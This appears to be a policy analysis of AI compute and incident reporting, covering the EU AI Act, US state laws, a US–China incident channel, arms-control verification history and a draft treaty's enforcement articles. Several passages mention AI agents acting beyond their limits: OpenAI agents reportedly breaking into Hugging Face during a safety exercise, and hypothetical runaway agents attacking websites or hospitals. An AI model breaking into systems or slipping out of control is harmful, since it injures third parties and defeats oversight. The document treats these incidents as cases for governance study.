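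These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model directly, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The EU has therefore combined a duty to report with a power to limit individual models. Whether a developer must report depends on the size of its training run, but the EU does not cap that size.

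The US Congress has not replaced the 2023 order, so no general federal law requires developers to report training runs or AI incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both use a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold to define which developers they cover, but neither includes the federal order's requirement that developers declare each training run and its size.

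| Measure | Threshold | What the government learns | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or a very large cluster | Training plans, security, safety tests | Quarterly, under a rule never finished |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | That the model exists, then serious incidents | Two weeks for the first notice |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Serious incidents, plus risk summaries from the largest firms | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
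| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The state laws could also be undone. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. A court can strike down a state law, or Congress can override it. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, as happened to Biden's. The European duty is harder to remove, because the European Parliament and most member governments must agree to change the Act.

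### The US–China incident channel

Reporting between governments on AI is much newer. American and Chinese officials held one official dialogue on AI, in May 2024, and then none for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks. In September the United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (ABC News, 2026).

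The two governments announced the result at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match almost word for word. They establish a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses the usual term. Neither defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

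Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the American side, suggested that future talks might deal with autonomous agents that nobody can control and with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. On 10 November he said that the channel would let the two sides alert each other directly to serious incidents. He expected the wider dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

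Experts who spoke to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, gave more concrete examples of what might set off an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Much like a missile notice, an alert in either case would let one government tell the other that an apparent attack was unintended.

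The comparison fails on timing, because a state plans a missile test and can give notice a day ahead, while an AI accident is unplanned and the developer may be slow to learn of it. In July 2026, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the US government would have had no useful information to give China for a week.

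Triolo also argued that each government needs a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents before the two can agree on which ones to share. In the United States, SB 53 requires developers to report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may share the reports with the federal government. But developers can take up to fifteen days to file a report unless lives are in danger. China may be better placed, because since November 2025 it has required companies that run networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, and a break-in by an AI agent would normally count as one.

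A common threshold for reporting will be difficult to set. If it is too low, each government will keep telling its rival about its own companies' security failures, and if it is too high, neither will use the channel until there is a disaster. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Another weakness of the dialogue is that it is part of the trade talks, where the two countries fight over chips. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, established the dialogue within them. Days before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI hardware, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

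China has cut this kind of contact before. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several military talks, including meetings under a 1998 agreement on safety at sea. That agreement aims to stop ships and aircraft from colliding and sets no limits on forces. Its working group met again in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). So an unrelated dispute can still interrupt a reporting channel that has no limit attached, but the two sides can restart it fairly easily, since neither has to accuse the other of breaking a cap in the meantime.

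Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the next session of the AI dialogue was scheduled for 27 November. In early December the US and Chinese militaries were still negotiating a separate memorandum on preventing accidents, and Trump and Xi were about to meet again.

### A limit that nobody reports on

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced the reverse, a limit with no reporting. The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included the promise. China's official account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying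 that AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention military operations.

Even the American version is uncertain. In the same interview Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover far more than major operations. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander would satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that a week later neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

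Two years earlier, Xi and Joe Biden had agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise had no verification either, but it concerned one kind of decision, and both governments put it in their written accounts of the meeting.

It isn't obvious what a state could report to prove that it was keeping the newer promise. Satellite images can't show who authorised a strike, and a log with an officer's name would show only that somebody pressed a button. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends. Their army could then truthfully report that a human took part in every decision, even if the software made most of them.

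The incident channel is more useful for now than the promise on military AI, because a government can act on an alert. The promise may still influence how each army writes its own rules, but neither government can find out whether the other's rules reflect it unless the other chooses to say so.

### Does reporting lead to limits, or take their place?

Supporters of reporting often present it as a first step toward limits, and several proposed AI treaties begin with a transparency stage. The test-ban monitoring network is good evidence for this view. In 1976, an international group of scientists began working out how countries could pool seismic data to check a future ban. They ran three large trials between 1984 and 1995, and their work shaped the network that the 1996 treaty adopted. Negotiators could draw on that work when discussing whether such a system was feasible.

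In the Stockholm agreement of 1986, the forerunner of the Vienna Document, the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military exercises on its own territory. A year later, it signed a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, with far more intrusive inspections. Mikhail Gorbachev's desire for better relations and lower military spending probably explains both agreements, so their order is only weak evidence that the first helped lead to the second.

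American compute reporting also established a threshold that is still in use. The 2023 executive order was revoked, but California and New York adopted its figure of 10²⁶ FLOP. Treaty negotiators would have one less thing to settle if they used a definition that companies already apply in their compliance work, although better algorithms will make any fixed number less meaningful.

The opposite worry is that reporting lets governments look active while avoiding anything that would bind them. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual reports since 1986 and still have no inspectors. Some American officials want the AI dialogue to remain only talk. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan, 2026). But China's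 foreign ministry calls the dialogue an "important pathway" to global AI governance and wants the United Nations at the centre of it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

If McGuire is right, a compute limit was not on offer, so the channel has displaced very little. The same is largely true of the Biological Weapons Convention's annual reports, which had little to do with the American rejection of the 2001 protocol. Reporting can replace a limit only if some government was willing to accept the limit, and in these cases it is hard to find one that was.

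Trump's position has moved a little since the channel was agreed. In September he accepted the alert system but was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead. On 20 November he announced, without giving any detail, that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). It is doubtful that the channel led to this change, because the dialogue had barely begun and Trump was under domestic pressure over technology failures.

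Whether reporting helps prepare for a limit depends largely on what states report. The seismologists spent twenty years exchanging the same signals that would be needed to verify a test ban. An alert about a runaway agent might build trust between the officials who handle it, but it would not reveal how many AI chips a country has or how large its training runs are. The notices that developers send to the European Commission are more relevant to a limit because they identify models by training compute. But they cover only models for the European market, so a Chinese or American laboratory would not have to report a larger model trained only for domestic use.

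## Which party loses more when information is withheld?

When two states stop reporting to each other, the state less able to gather information on its own usually loses more knowledge. It may still benefit overall, because it also stops revealing its own secrets, and keeping them may matter more to it than the knowledge it lost. If the United States and China agreed to report their AI chips and then stopped, the United States would probably lose more knowledge, because China publishes less about its chips. But the United States also leads in computing power, so it has more to hide from a rival trying to catch up.

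### Why states refuse inspections that could help them both

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit their arms, even when doing so would save both sides money, mainly because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, since inspectors with enough access would catch it, but the access that proves compliance can also show an enemy where to strike.

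Their model has two states, A and B. A wants to stop B from arming. In each round, A can end the game by taking costly action against B, such as war or an arms build-up of its own. Otherwise it offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest in arms secretly. Each attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. A learns of a success at once and detects a failed attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher if B is open to monitoring.

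A deal works only if B would rather keep it than cheat. When B stays closed and A relies on its own intelligence, that requires:

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

*S* is what the two states save by making a deal, *G* is how much better off B would be if newly armed than if punished, and *δ* is the weight they give to the next round compared with this one. The left side is the reward B risks losing if A finds out it cheated, and the right side is what B expects to gain by cheating.

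Suppose, for illustration, that the whole dispute is worth 100 and a conflict would leave A with 60 and B with 20, so a deal saves 20. Once newly armed, B would have 70, a gain of 50. An attempt costs 1, and *δ* is 0.99. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, A must be able to detect at least 11 per cent of failed attempts. If B can arm twice as fast, with a 20 per cent chance of success, A must be able to detect at least 31 per cent, almost three times the share.

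If A's own intelligence is too weak for this, B can let A see more. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections exposed nothing else, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspections may also improve A's prospects in a conflict. In the example, with a 10 per cent chance of success, B can't safely allow them if they raise the value of conflict to A from 60 to more than about 76, because A would then do better exploiting what it had learned than offering B enough to keep the deal. If A needs more access than B can safely give, no deal is possible.

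Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a weapons programme. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took this obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think full inspections would have prevented the war. That seems too confident, because the United States wanted Saddam gone and might have found another reason to invade.

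Between the two world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could watch it. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, which only inspectors could have tracked. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it. The Admiralty worried about France finding out, as well as enemies, because France relied on Britain's promise to help against Germany and might have stopped believing it.

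The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited launchers in SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which made inspections unnecessary. Talks on intermediate-range missiles first stalled over an American demand for inspections anywhere at any time. The Americans then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower ones, including scans at a Soviet factory gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. Coe and Vaynman also found that Soviet political leaders had come to believe that their generals were mostly hiding disorder in the army, and that exposing it would embarrass the generals without weakening the country.

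This change of mind also makes the theory harder to test. The trade-off is partly a matter of opinion, and the evidence that it was severe comes largely from the negotiations that failed. Officials who oppose an agreement for other reasons can always cite the risk of spying.

### When military and civilian uses look alike

How much inspectors need to see depends on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies on two traits. The first was how easily an outsider could tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second was how widely armed forces and the economy used it, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

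| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits with few or no inspections, as with warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Limits with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear fuel | Almost no limits, as with cyber weapons and drones |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the bottom right a "dead zone". Satellites entered this category during the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it, and by then armies and businesses both relied on satellites for many purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a ban without inspections and that inspections would expose too much. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention,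 which has no inspectors.

Vaynman and Volpe also explain SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched military missiles and space rockets from similar pads, using the same boosters. By 1971 it kept its missiles in silos and launched larger rockets into space from well-known sites, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe say better satellites had little to do with this. Better satellites and the Soviet changes probably both helped, since a clear photograph is of limited use if the two kinds of rocket look the same.

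They expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and states will not want to show each other that code. This forecast may be too pessimistic for a limit on training compute. Their study left out parts such as microprocessors, which are not weapons in themselves, so it did not test limits on chips. Inspectors would also not need to tell military training runs from civilian ones if a cap applied to every large run.

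Coe and Vaynman mention a similar idea for the interwar years. The powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but ruinous for their economies. A compute cap would be less drastic, but it would still restrict civilian research to make military research easier to monitor. It would also leave unrelated secrets at risk, because the same data centre may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and a research laboratory.

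### Adding up the loss on each side

If two states suspend reporting together, each loses assurance (what it could learn only from the other side's reports) but avoids exposure (the harm its own reports did by revealing its weaknesses or plans). Its net loss is the assurance it loses minus the exposure it avoids.

One way to measure lost assurance is by hedging cost, which is what a state spends to guard against the worst case it can't rule out. In an invented example, two rivals, an open society with a free press and a closed society, each have 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. Each wants enough chips that there is only a 5 per cent chance the other has more. If the errors in their estimates follow a normal distribution, each needs 1.645 standard deviations more than its central estimate of the other's stock.

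| | Open party | Closed party |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the rival with reports | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Uncertainty about the rival without reports | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Extra chips needed as a hedge | about 411,000 | about 82,000 |

On assurance alone, the open party loses five times as much as the closed party. The uncertainties in the table are standard deviations. The open party's uncertainty rises by 250,000 chips, and multiplying that by 1.645 gives the extra 411,000 chips it needs. The closed party needs only a fifth as many extra chips because it can still read its rival's newspapers and company accounts.

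The result changes if the open party also has valuable secrets. Suppose hiding its chips and projects is worth 500,000 H100-equivalents to it. It then gains about 89,000 from the suspension, even though it knows much less about its rival than before. The closed party gains from the suspension if its own secrets are worth more than 82,000.

The open party's loss depends as much on how cautious it is as on what is withheld. To be 99 per cent sure of matching its rival, it would need about 582,000 extra chips, and suspension would leave it even worse off. A government cannot determine the right level of caution by measurement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from the 1963 test-ban talks, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable. The two sides never agreed on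 a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

The example also leaves out how the closed party might respond to its rival's purchase. If it sees its rival buy 411,000 chips and buys the same number, its own cost rises from 82,000 chips to about 493,000. It would then gain from suspension only if its secrecy were worth more than that. A state that withholds information can therefore face a large cost itself, because its rival's hedge becomes a new threat.

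In 1951 the CIA made a rough comparison of what each side would gain from a proposed census of American and Soviet forces. Coe and Vaynman found that the results were mixed. The agency thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, because the Soviets knew little about American work. It expected the United States to gain more on general matters such as the economy and the quality of training, because the Soviet Union was so closed.

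Public demands for inspections don't reliably show which side would lose more without them. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and be blamed.

### The missile gap, 1957–1961

After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, American analysts had to estimate its missile force with very little evidence. Neither side had suspended reporting, because no agreement required it, but the episode shows how much harm can result when only one side lacks information about the other.

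In August 1958, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, after the first successful spy satellites, they estimated it had 10 to 25 launchers. Historians now think it had about four. Soviet analysts had an easier task, because American newspapers and congressional hearings discussed American missile plans in detail.

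The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The build-up also had other causes, since the air force wanted even more missiles and the supposed missile gap had helped John F. Kennedy win the 1960 election. Still, McNamara had approved much of the build-up himself, so his view deserves some weight.

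The missile gap also shows a weakness in the chip example, which assumes that a state's central estimate stays accurate and only the range around it widens. In 1958 the central estimate was far too high. A government that hedges upwards from an inflated estimate will spend more than the example implies.

Secrecy helped the Soviet Union for a while. Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the boast was more credible because Americans were unsure how many he had. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was well ahead, which ended the bluff. Khrushchev then faced a much larger American force than he might have if his own had been visible from the start. The following year he sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up the difference.

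In that sense, exposure made the Soviet Union more dangerous for a time. Acton (2012), in *Transparency and Strategic Stability*, warns that openness, which governments often treat as harmless, can set off an arms build-up or make nuclear use more likely. Satellites collected this information without Soviet consent, but a treaty that forced a weak state to reveal its weakness could have a similar effect.

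### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in 1990, is a closer test because one party stopped reporting and the others had to respond. The treaty capped tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The parties gave each other detailed lists of their equipment every year and accepted inspections. Vaynman and Volpe note that the parties also limited when and where inspectors could go, to protect other military secrets.

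Russia suspended the treaty in December 2007. It stopped sending its annual data and refused inspections, though it said it had no plans for a large build-up. The NATO members kept sending Russia their own data for almost four years. In November 2011 the United States stopped, and its allies followed, but they continued to exchange data with the other parties. The United States also offered to tell Russia about any significant changes in American forces in Europe.

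The NATO countries probably would not have kept sending reports for so long with nothing in return if the reports had been very revealing. They had little to lose, because their forces were shrinking and parliaments and newspapers discussed those forces openly. They also hoped that Russia would come back. Because NATO's forces were shrinking and openly discussed, Russia probably lost little when the reports stopped. Its close ally Belarus also remained in the treaty and could have passed on the reports it received.

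The larger NATO states lost more than Russia did, but they had other sources of information. Russia still sent yearly figures under the Vienna Document, and until 2021 it allowed observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty. The United States also had satellites.

Georgia had much less to fall back on. It was a party to the treaty and bordered the North Caucasus, where special limits had applied to Russian equipment. The suspension deprived it of regular information about the Russian forces nearest to it, and it could not launch satellites to replace that information. Eight months later, Russia and Georgia went to war. Treaty data would not have prevented the war, and Georgia could hardly have missed the growing tension.

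The NATO countries also showed an advantage of agreements with many parties when they withheld data from Russia alone. The other parties to the European treaty could stop sending data to Russia and still keep each other informed. New START had only two parties, so each could respond to the other's withholding only by withholding its own data.

### What each side lost under New START

American officials consistently said they valued the information they got from New START. General John Hyten, who then commanded American nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2019 that the treaty's verification gave him important insight into what Russia was doing.

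Russia seems to have valued American data less. It made no inspection request after the pandemic halt began, and a government that badly wanted to send inspectors would probably have pressed harder, despite sanctions and travel restrictions. Russia could also learn a good deal from the American budget and congressional hearings.

The exception was the disputed conversion of American submarine tubes and bombers. Russia had less information about it than the United States did, even though the United States was the more open country.

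Russia also had more reason to fear exposure after Ukrainian drones struck a bomber base at Engels in December 2022. But withholding the reports hid little, because the base's location was well known and satellites could photograph the bombers. Moscow's quarrel with Washington over Ukraine explains the decision to withhold them better than any calculation about secrecy does. The United States had been gaining more from the exchange, so it probably lost more when the exchange stopped.

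### Leaders, laggards and AI

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs to each other in advance and let monitors check them, giving each warning of what the other was doing. He argues that this appeals to both only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If the first state to reach a certain level of AI could stay ahead for good, warning would help the state that was behind to respond in time and would weaken the leader's advantage. The leader would then have little reason to join, and good reason to stop reporting if it had already joined.

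This argument holds only if the leader knows it is ahead. A country that overestimates its lead would give up warning when it most needed it, as the United States might have done if it had been complacent before Sputnik. Reports also help a leader that wants to know how much time it has for safety work. But the basic point seems right. In the chip example, a state with a large and valuable lead is the most likely to value secrecy at more than 411,000 chips.

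Reports can also change how carefully rivals behave. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of care. Surprisingly, the danger in this model rises as teams learn more about each other.

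Suppose that two teams' capabilities are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that each team regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. If neither team knows either capability, both do best by choosing a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

Suppose both teams know both capabilities. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, it can take only 0.2 of care. If it took 0.5, the laggard could win by taking slightly less than 0.3, and it would prefer that to losing. The average gap between two such teams is one third, so the leader's care also averages one third, and the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent.

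The chance of disaster varies widely around this average. With a lead of 0.9 it is only 10 per cent, because the leader can be careful and still stay ahead, while with a lead of 0.05 it is 95 per cent. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, build a related model in which states that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and take fewer safety precautions. When reporting stops, the effect on risk therefore depends partly on what the reports would have shown.

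An experiment suggests that people respond to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind, and the researchers varied how much risk the unsafe option carried. Their choices depended more on the state of the competition than on the level of risk. A report telling a government that it was behind might therefore make it less careful. But the participants risked only their own results in a simple game, and a government might react differently because it has more advisers and far more to lose.

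These findings concern information about who is ahead, but information about whether a rival has stopped is more helpful. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms developing AI. If the risk of disaster is high enough compared with profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. When the firms can't reliably see whether others have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each carries on in the hope that another will give up first.

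A compute report can be limited to a statement that no run exceeded the cap, which helps each side to stop, or it can list every chip and training run, which also shows how close the race is. A state that wants to protect its lead could reasonably object to the list and still welcome the statement. If both governments end all reporting, they lose the reassurance as well as the figures that might have made them race harder.

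Uncertainty about the technology may encourage restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard who may or may not be able to build superintelligence. When both are confident that it is possible and neither fears a catastrophe enough to hold back, the laggard becomes desperate and the frontrunner overconfident. When both have moderate doubts, a pause makes sense in a wider range of cases because neither can be sure of winning. This uncertainty is about what AI can do, so hiding data centres from a rival would not create it. Hiding a failed training run might leave the rival with less doubt, because it would not learn how hard the problem was.

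All these models leave out much that matters to governments, such as alliances and elections, and in all of them, more safety means slower progress. Still, their disagreement is a reason not to assume that more reporting is always safer.

### Is the United States or China easier to observe?

For chips, the United States is easier to observe. Nvidia publishes its sales every quarter, large cloud companies tell shareholders what they spend on data centres, and power companies and local councils handle many data centre applications publicly. Outsiders can't add all this up exactly, but they have several ways to check a total.

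Estimates for China vary much more. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official responsible for export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some private analysts thought it could make several times as many. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which a count of chips inside China would miss.

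Epoch AI's 2025 count of known AI clusters put about three-quarters of their computing power in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. The count covered only a small part of the world's total, and if China hides its clusters better than other countries do, its true share is higher. The figures are also more than a year old, and the industry is growing fast. For these reasons, they are better evidence of how hard it is to count clusters than of China's present position.

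For training runs, the comparison can go the other way. Several leading Chinese developers publish details of how they trained their models and let anyone download them. DeepSeek, for example, reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rough rule, training compute is six times the product of those two figures, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's training compute in 2023. A Chinese analyst might therefore know roughly how many chips an American company owned but not how much of their capacity went into its latest model.

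Published models do little to expose deliberate cheating, because a developer that broke a cap would not publicize the training run. They do show that even an open society keeps some information secret. American companies have commercial reasons to hide their training methods, and China may depend on reports about those methods as much as the United States depends on reports about chips.

Each government also has sources that outsiders can't see, including satellites, spies and hackers. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that agreements are easier to reach when states can rely on this unilateral monitoring, because it creates no new exposure. It also predicts that tools such as AI will worsen the trade-off in some agreements by extracting more from the information inspectors collect. Daley applies this to compute, arguing that a series of reports that each seem harmless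 could together reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or where its chip supply is weakest, particularly if the rival stores them and analyses them later with better software.

If both countries suspended reporting, the United States would probably lose more assurance than China, because a hidden stock of chips is harder to estimate than a public one. China would avoid more exposure over its chips, while American companies might be glad to stop reporting their training runs. The United States is also ahead, and by Daley's argument a country that expects to stay ahead has less use for mutual warning. The United States could therefore lose more knowledge than China and still be the first to stop reporting.

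### States without satellites

Most governments are in a weaker position than either rival. They can buy commercial satellite images, but few can afford a large intelligence service to interpret them or find what they don't show. When the parties to an agreement share reports with everyone, these states learn things they could not discover alone.

The Open Skies Treaty, which came into force in 2002, let its members photograph each other's territory from the air and obtain copies of the photographs. The United States left in 2020, complaining of Russian violations. It could rely on better images from its own satellites, but many of its European allies could not. About ten European governments publicly regretted the American decision. After Russia left in 2021, the remaining members could no longer fly over the country most of them wanted to watch.

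A small state also can't realistically hedge by buying another 411,000 chips, as the two rivals in the chip example do. Its choices are to rely more heavily on an ally, accept the risk, or press for an international body that shares what it learns. Coe and Vaynman think a trusted third party could ease the trade-off for the large powers too, if it reported only whether a state was complying. But a government might not trust such a third party, given the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq.

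In AI, some of these states have information of their own to withhold. Daley points out that a US–China agreement would miss a lot without the countries that host rented data centres. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, South Korea makes much of their memory, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Their sales records could help show how many chips a country might have even if its government stopped reporting. Washington and Beijing would then depend partly on reports from states that can see much less of them in return.

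## How do proposed AI treaties tie compute reporting to compute limits?

Under the most detailed draft treaty, a state that stopped reporting could not lawfully keep running its large AI data centres. An earlier draft from 2023 puts the compute cap and the duty to report in separate articles, so a state could break one while complying with the other. A proposal from August 2026 sets no maximum size for training runs and would allow large ones as long as the state declared them and let monitors check them. No government has adopted any of these texts.

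### What the November 2025 draft requires

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. In November 2025 four of its researchers, Scher and colleagues, published a full treaty text with a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues published the paper again in conference proceedings in July 2026, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from May, gives the same thresholds:

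- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing model.
- A training run above 10²² FLOP needs a report and approval before it starts.
- Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility.

The thresholds in Scher and colleagues' draft are low. DeepSeek's V3 model used more than three times as much compute as the cap allows. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with thresholds, and the caps run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of the other proposals require licensing or monitoring only from 10²⁵ FLOP, while Scher and colleagues would require reports on runs a thousandth of that size. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them, so the draft restricts further training of old models but lets people keep using them.

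Under Article V, each state has 120 days to give a central technical body a register listing the type, number, location, serial numbers and connections of its covered chips. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, it must give 14 days' notice and get approval. Even broken chips stay on the register until officials certify their destruction.

Article IV requires the state to supply the code, give officials supervised access to the data and estimate the total compute before a training run above 10²² FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. New START required no such approval. When Russia moved a missile, it only had to notify the United States.

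Article I of the draft treaty contains the main promise, which is not to build superintelligence or let anyone else build it. Each party also undertakes in that article to carry out "all other obligations, measures, and verification arrangements". In a legal dispute over whether verification was essential to the bargain, the United States could cite this wording, whereas under New START it had to rely on the preamble and the status of the Protocol.

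### What happens if a party stops reporting

If a government stopped updating its register but promised to stay below the cap, much as Russia did with its warheads, it would break Article V 90 days after its last update. Any large cluster it set up after that at an undeclared site would be unlawful from the start.

Under this draft, a state that stopped reporting could also lose the right to use its existing large clusters, even to run old models for customers. Article VII requires owners to switch off their chips if the technical body concludes that it cannot tell whether the chips are doing something forbidden, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Article VI similarly halts production at any AI chip factory that nobody is tracking. Under New START, by contrast, the cap of 1,550 warheads did not change when reports stopped.

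The weakness is that the state would have to switch off its own machines, which a government that has just expelled inspectors may not do. Article VII also provides for remote deactivation, but the technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues think on-chip controls able to resist a determined government could take two to five years to develop.

A party with a concern would notify the other side, which would have to acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days for an explanation. If the explanation didn't settle the matter, the case could go to the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

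Article XII defines these actions, which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. To act, a state must have credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it must try measures such as sanctions first. It must also announce publicly what would make it stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

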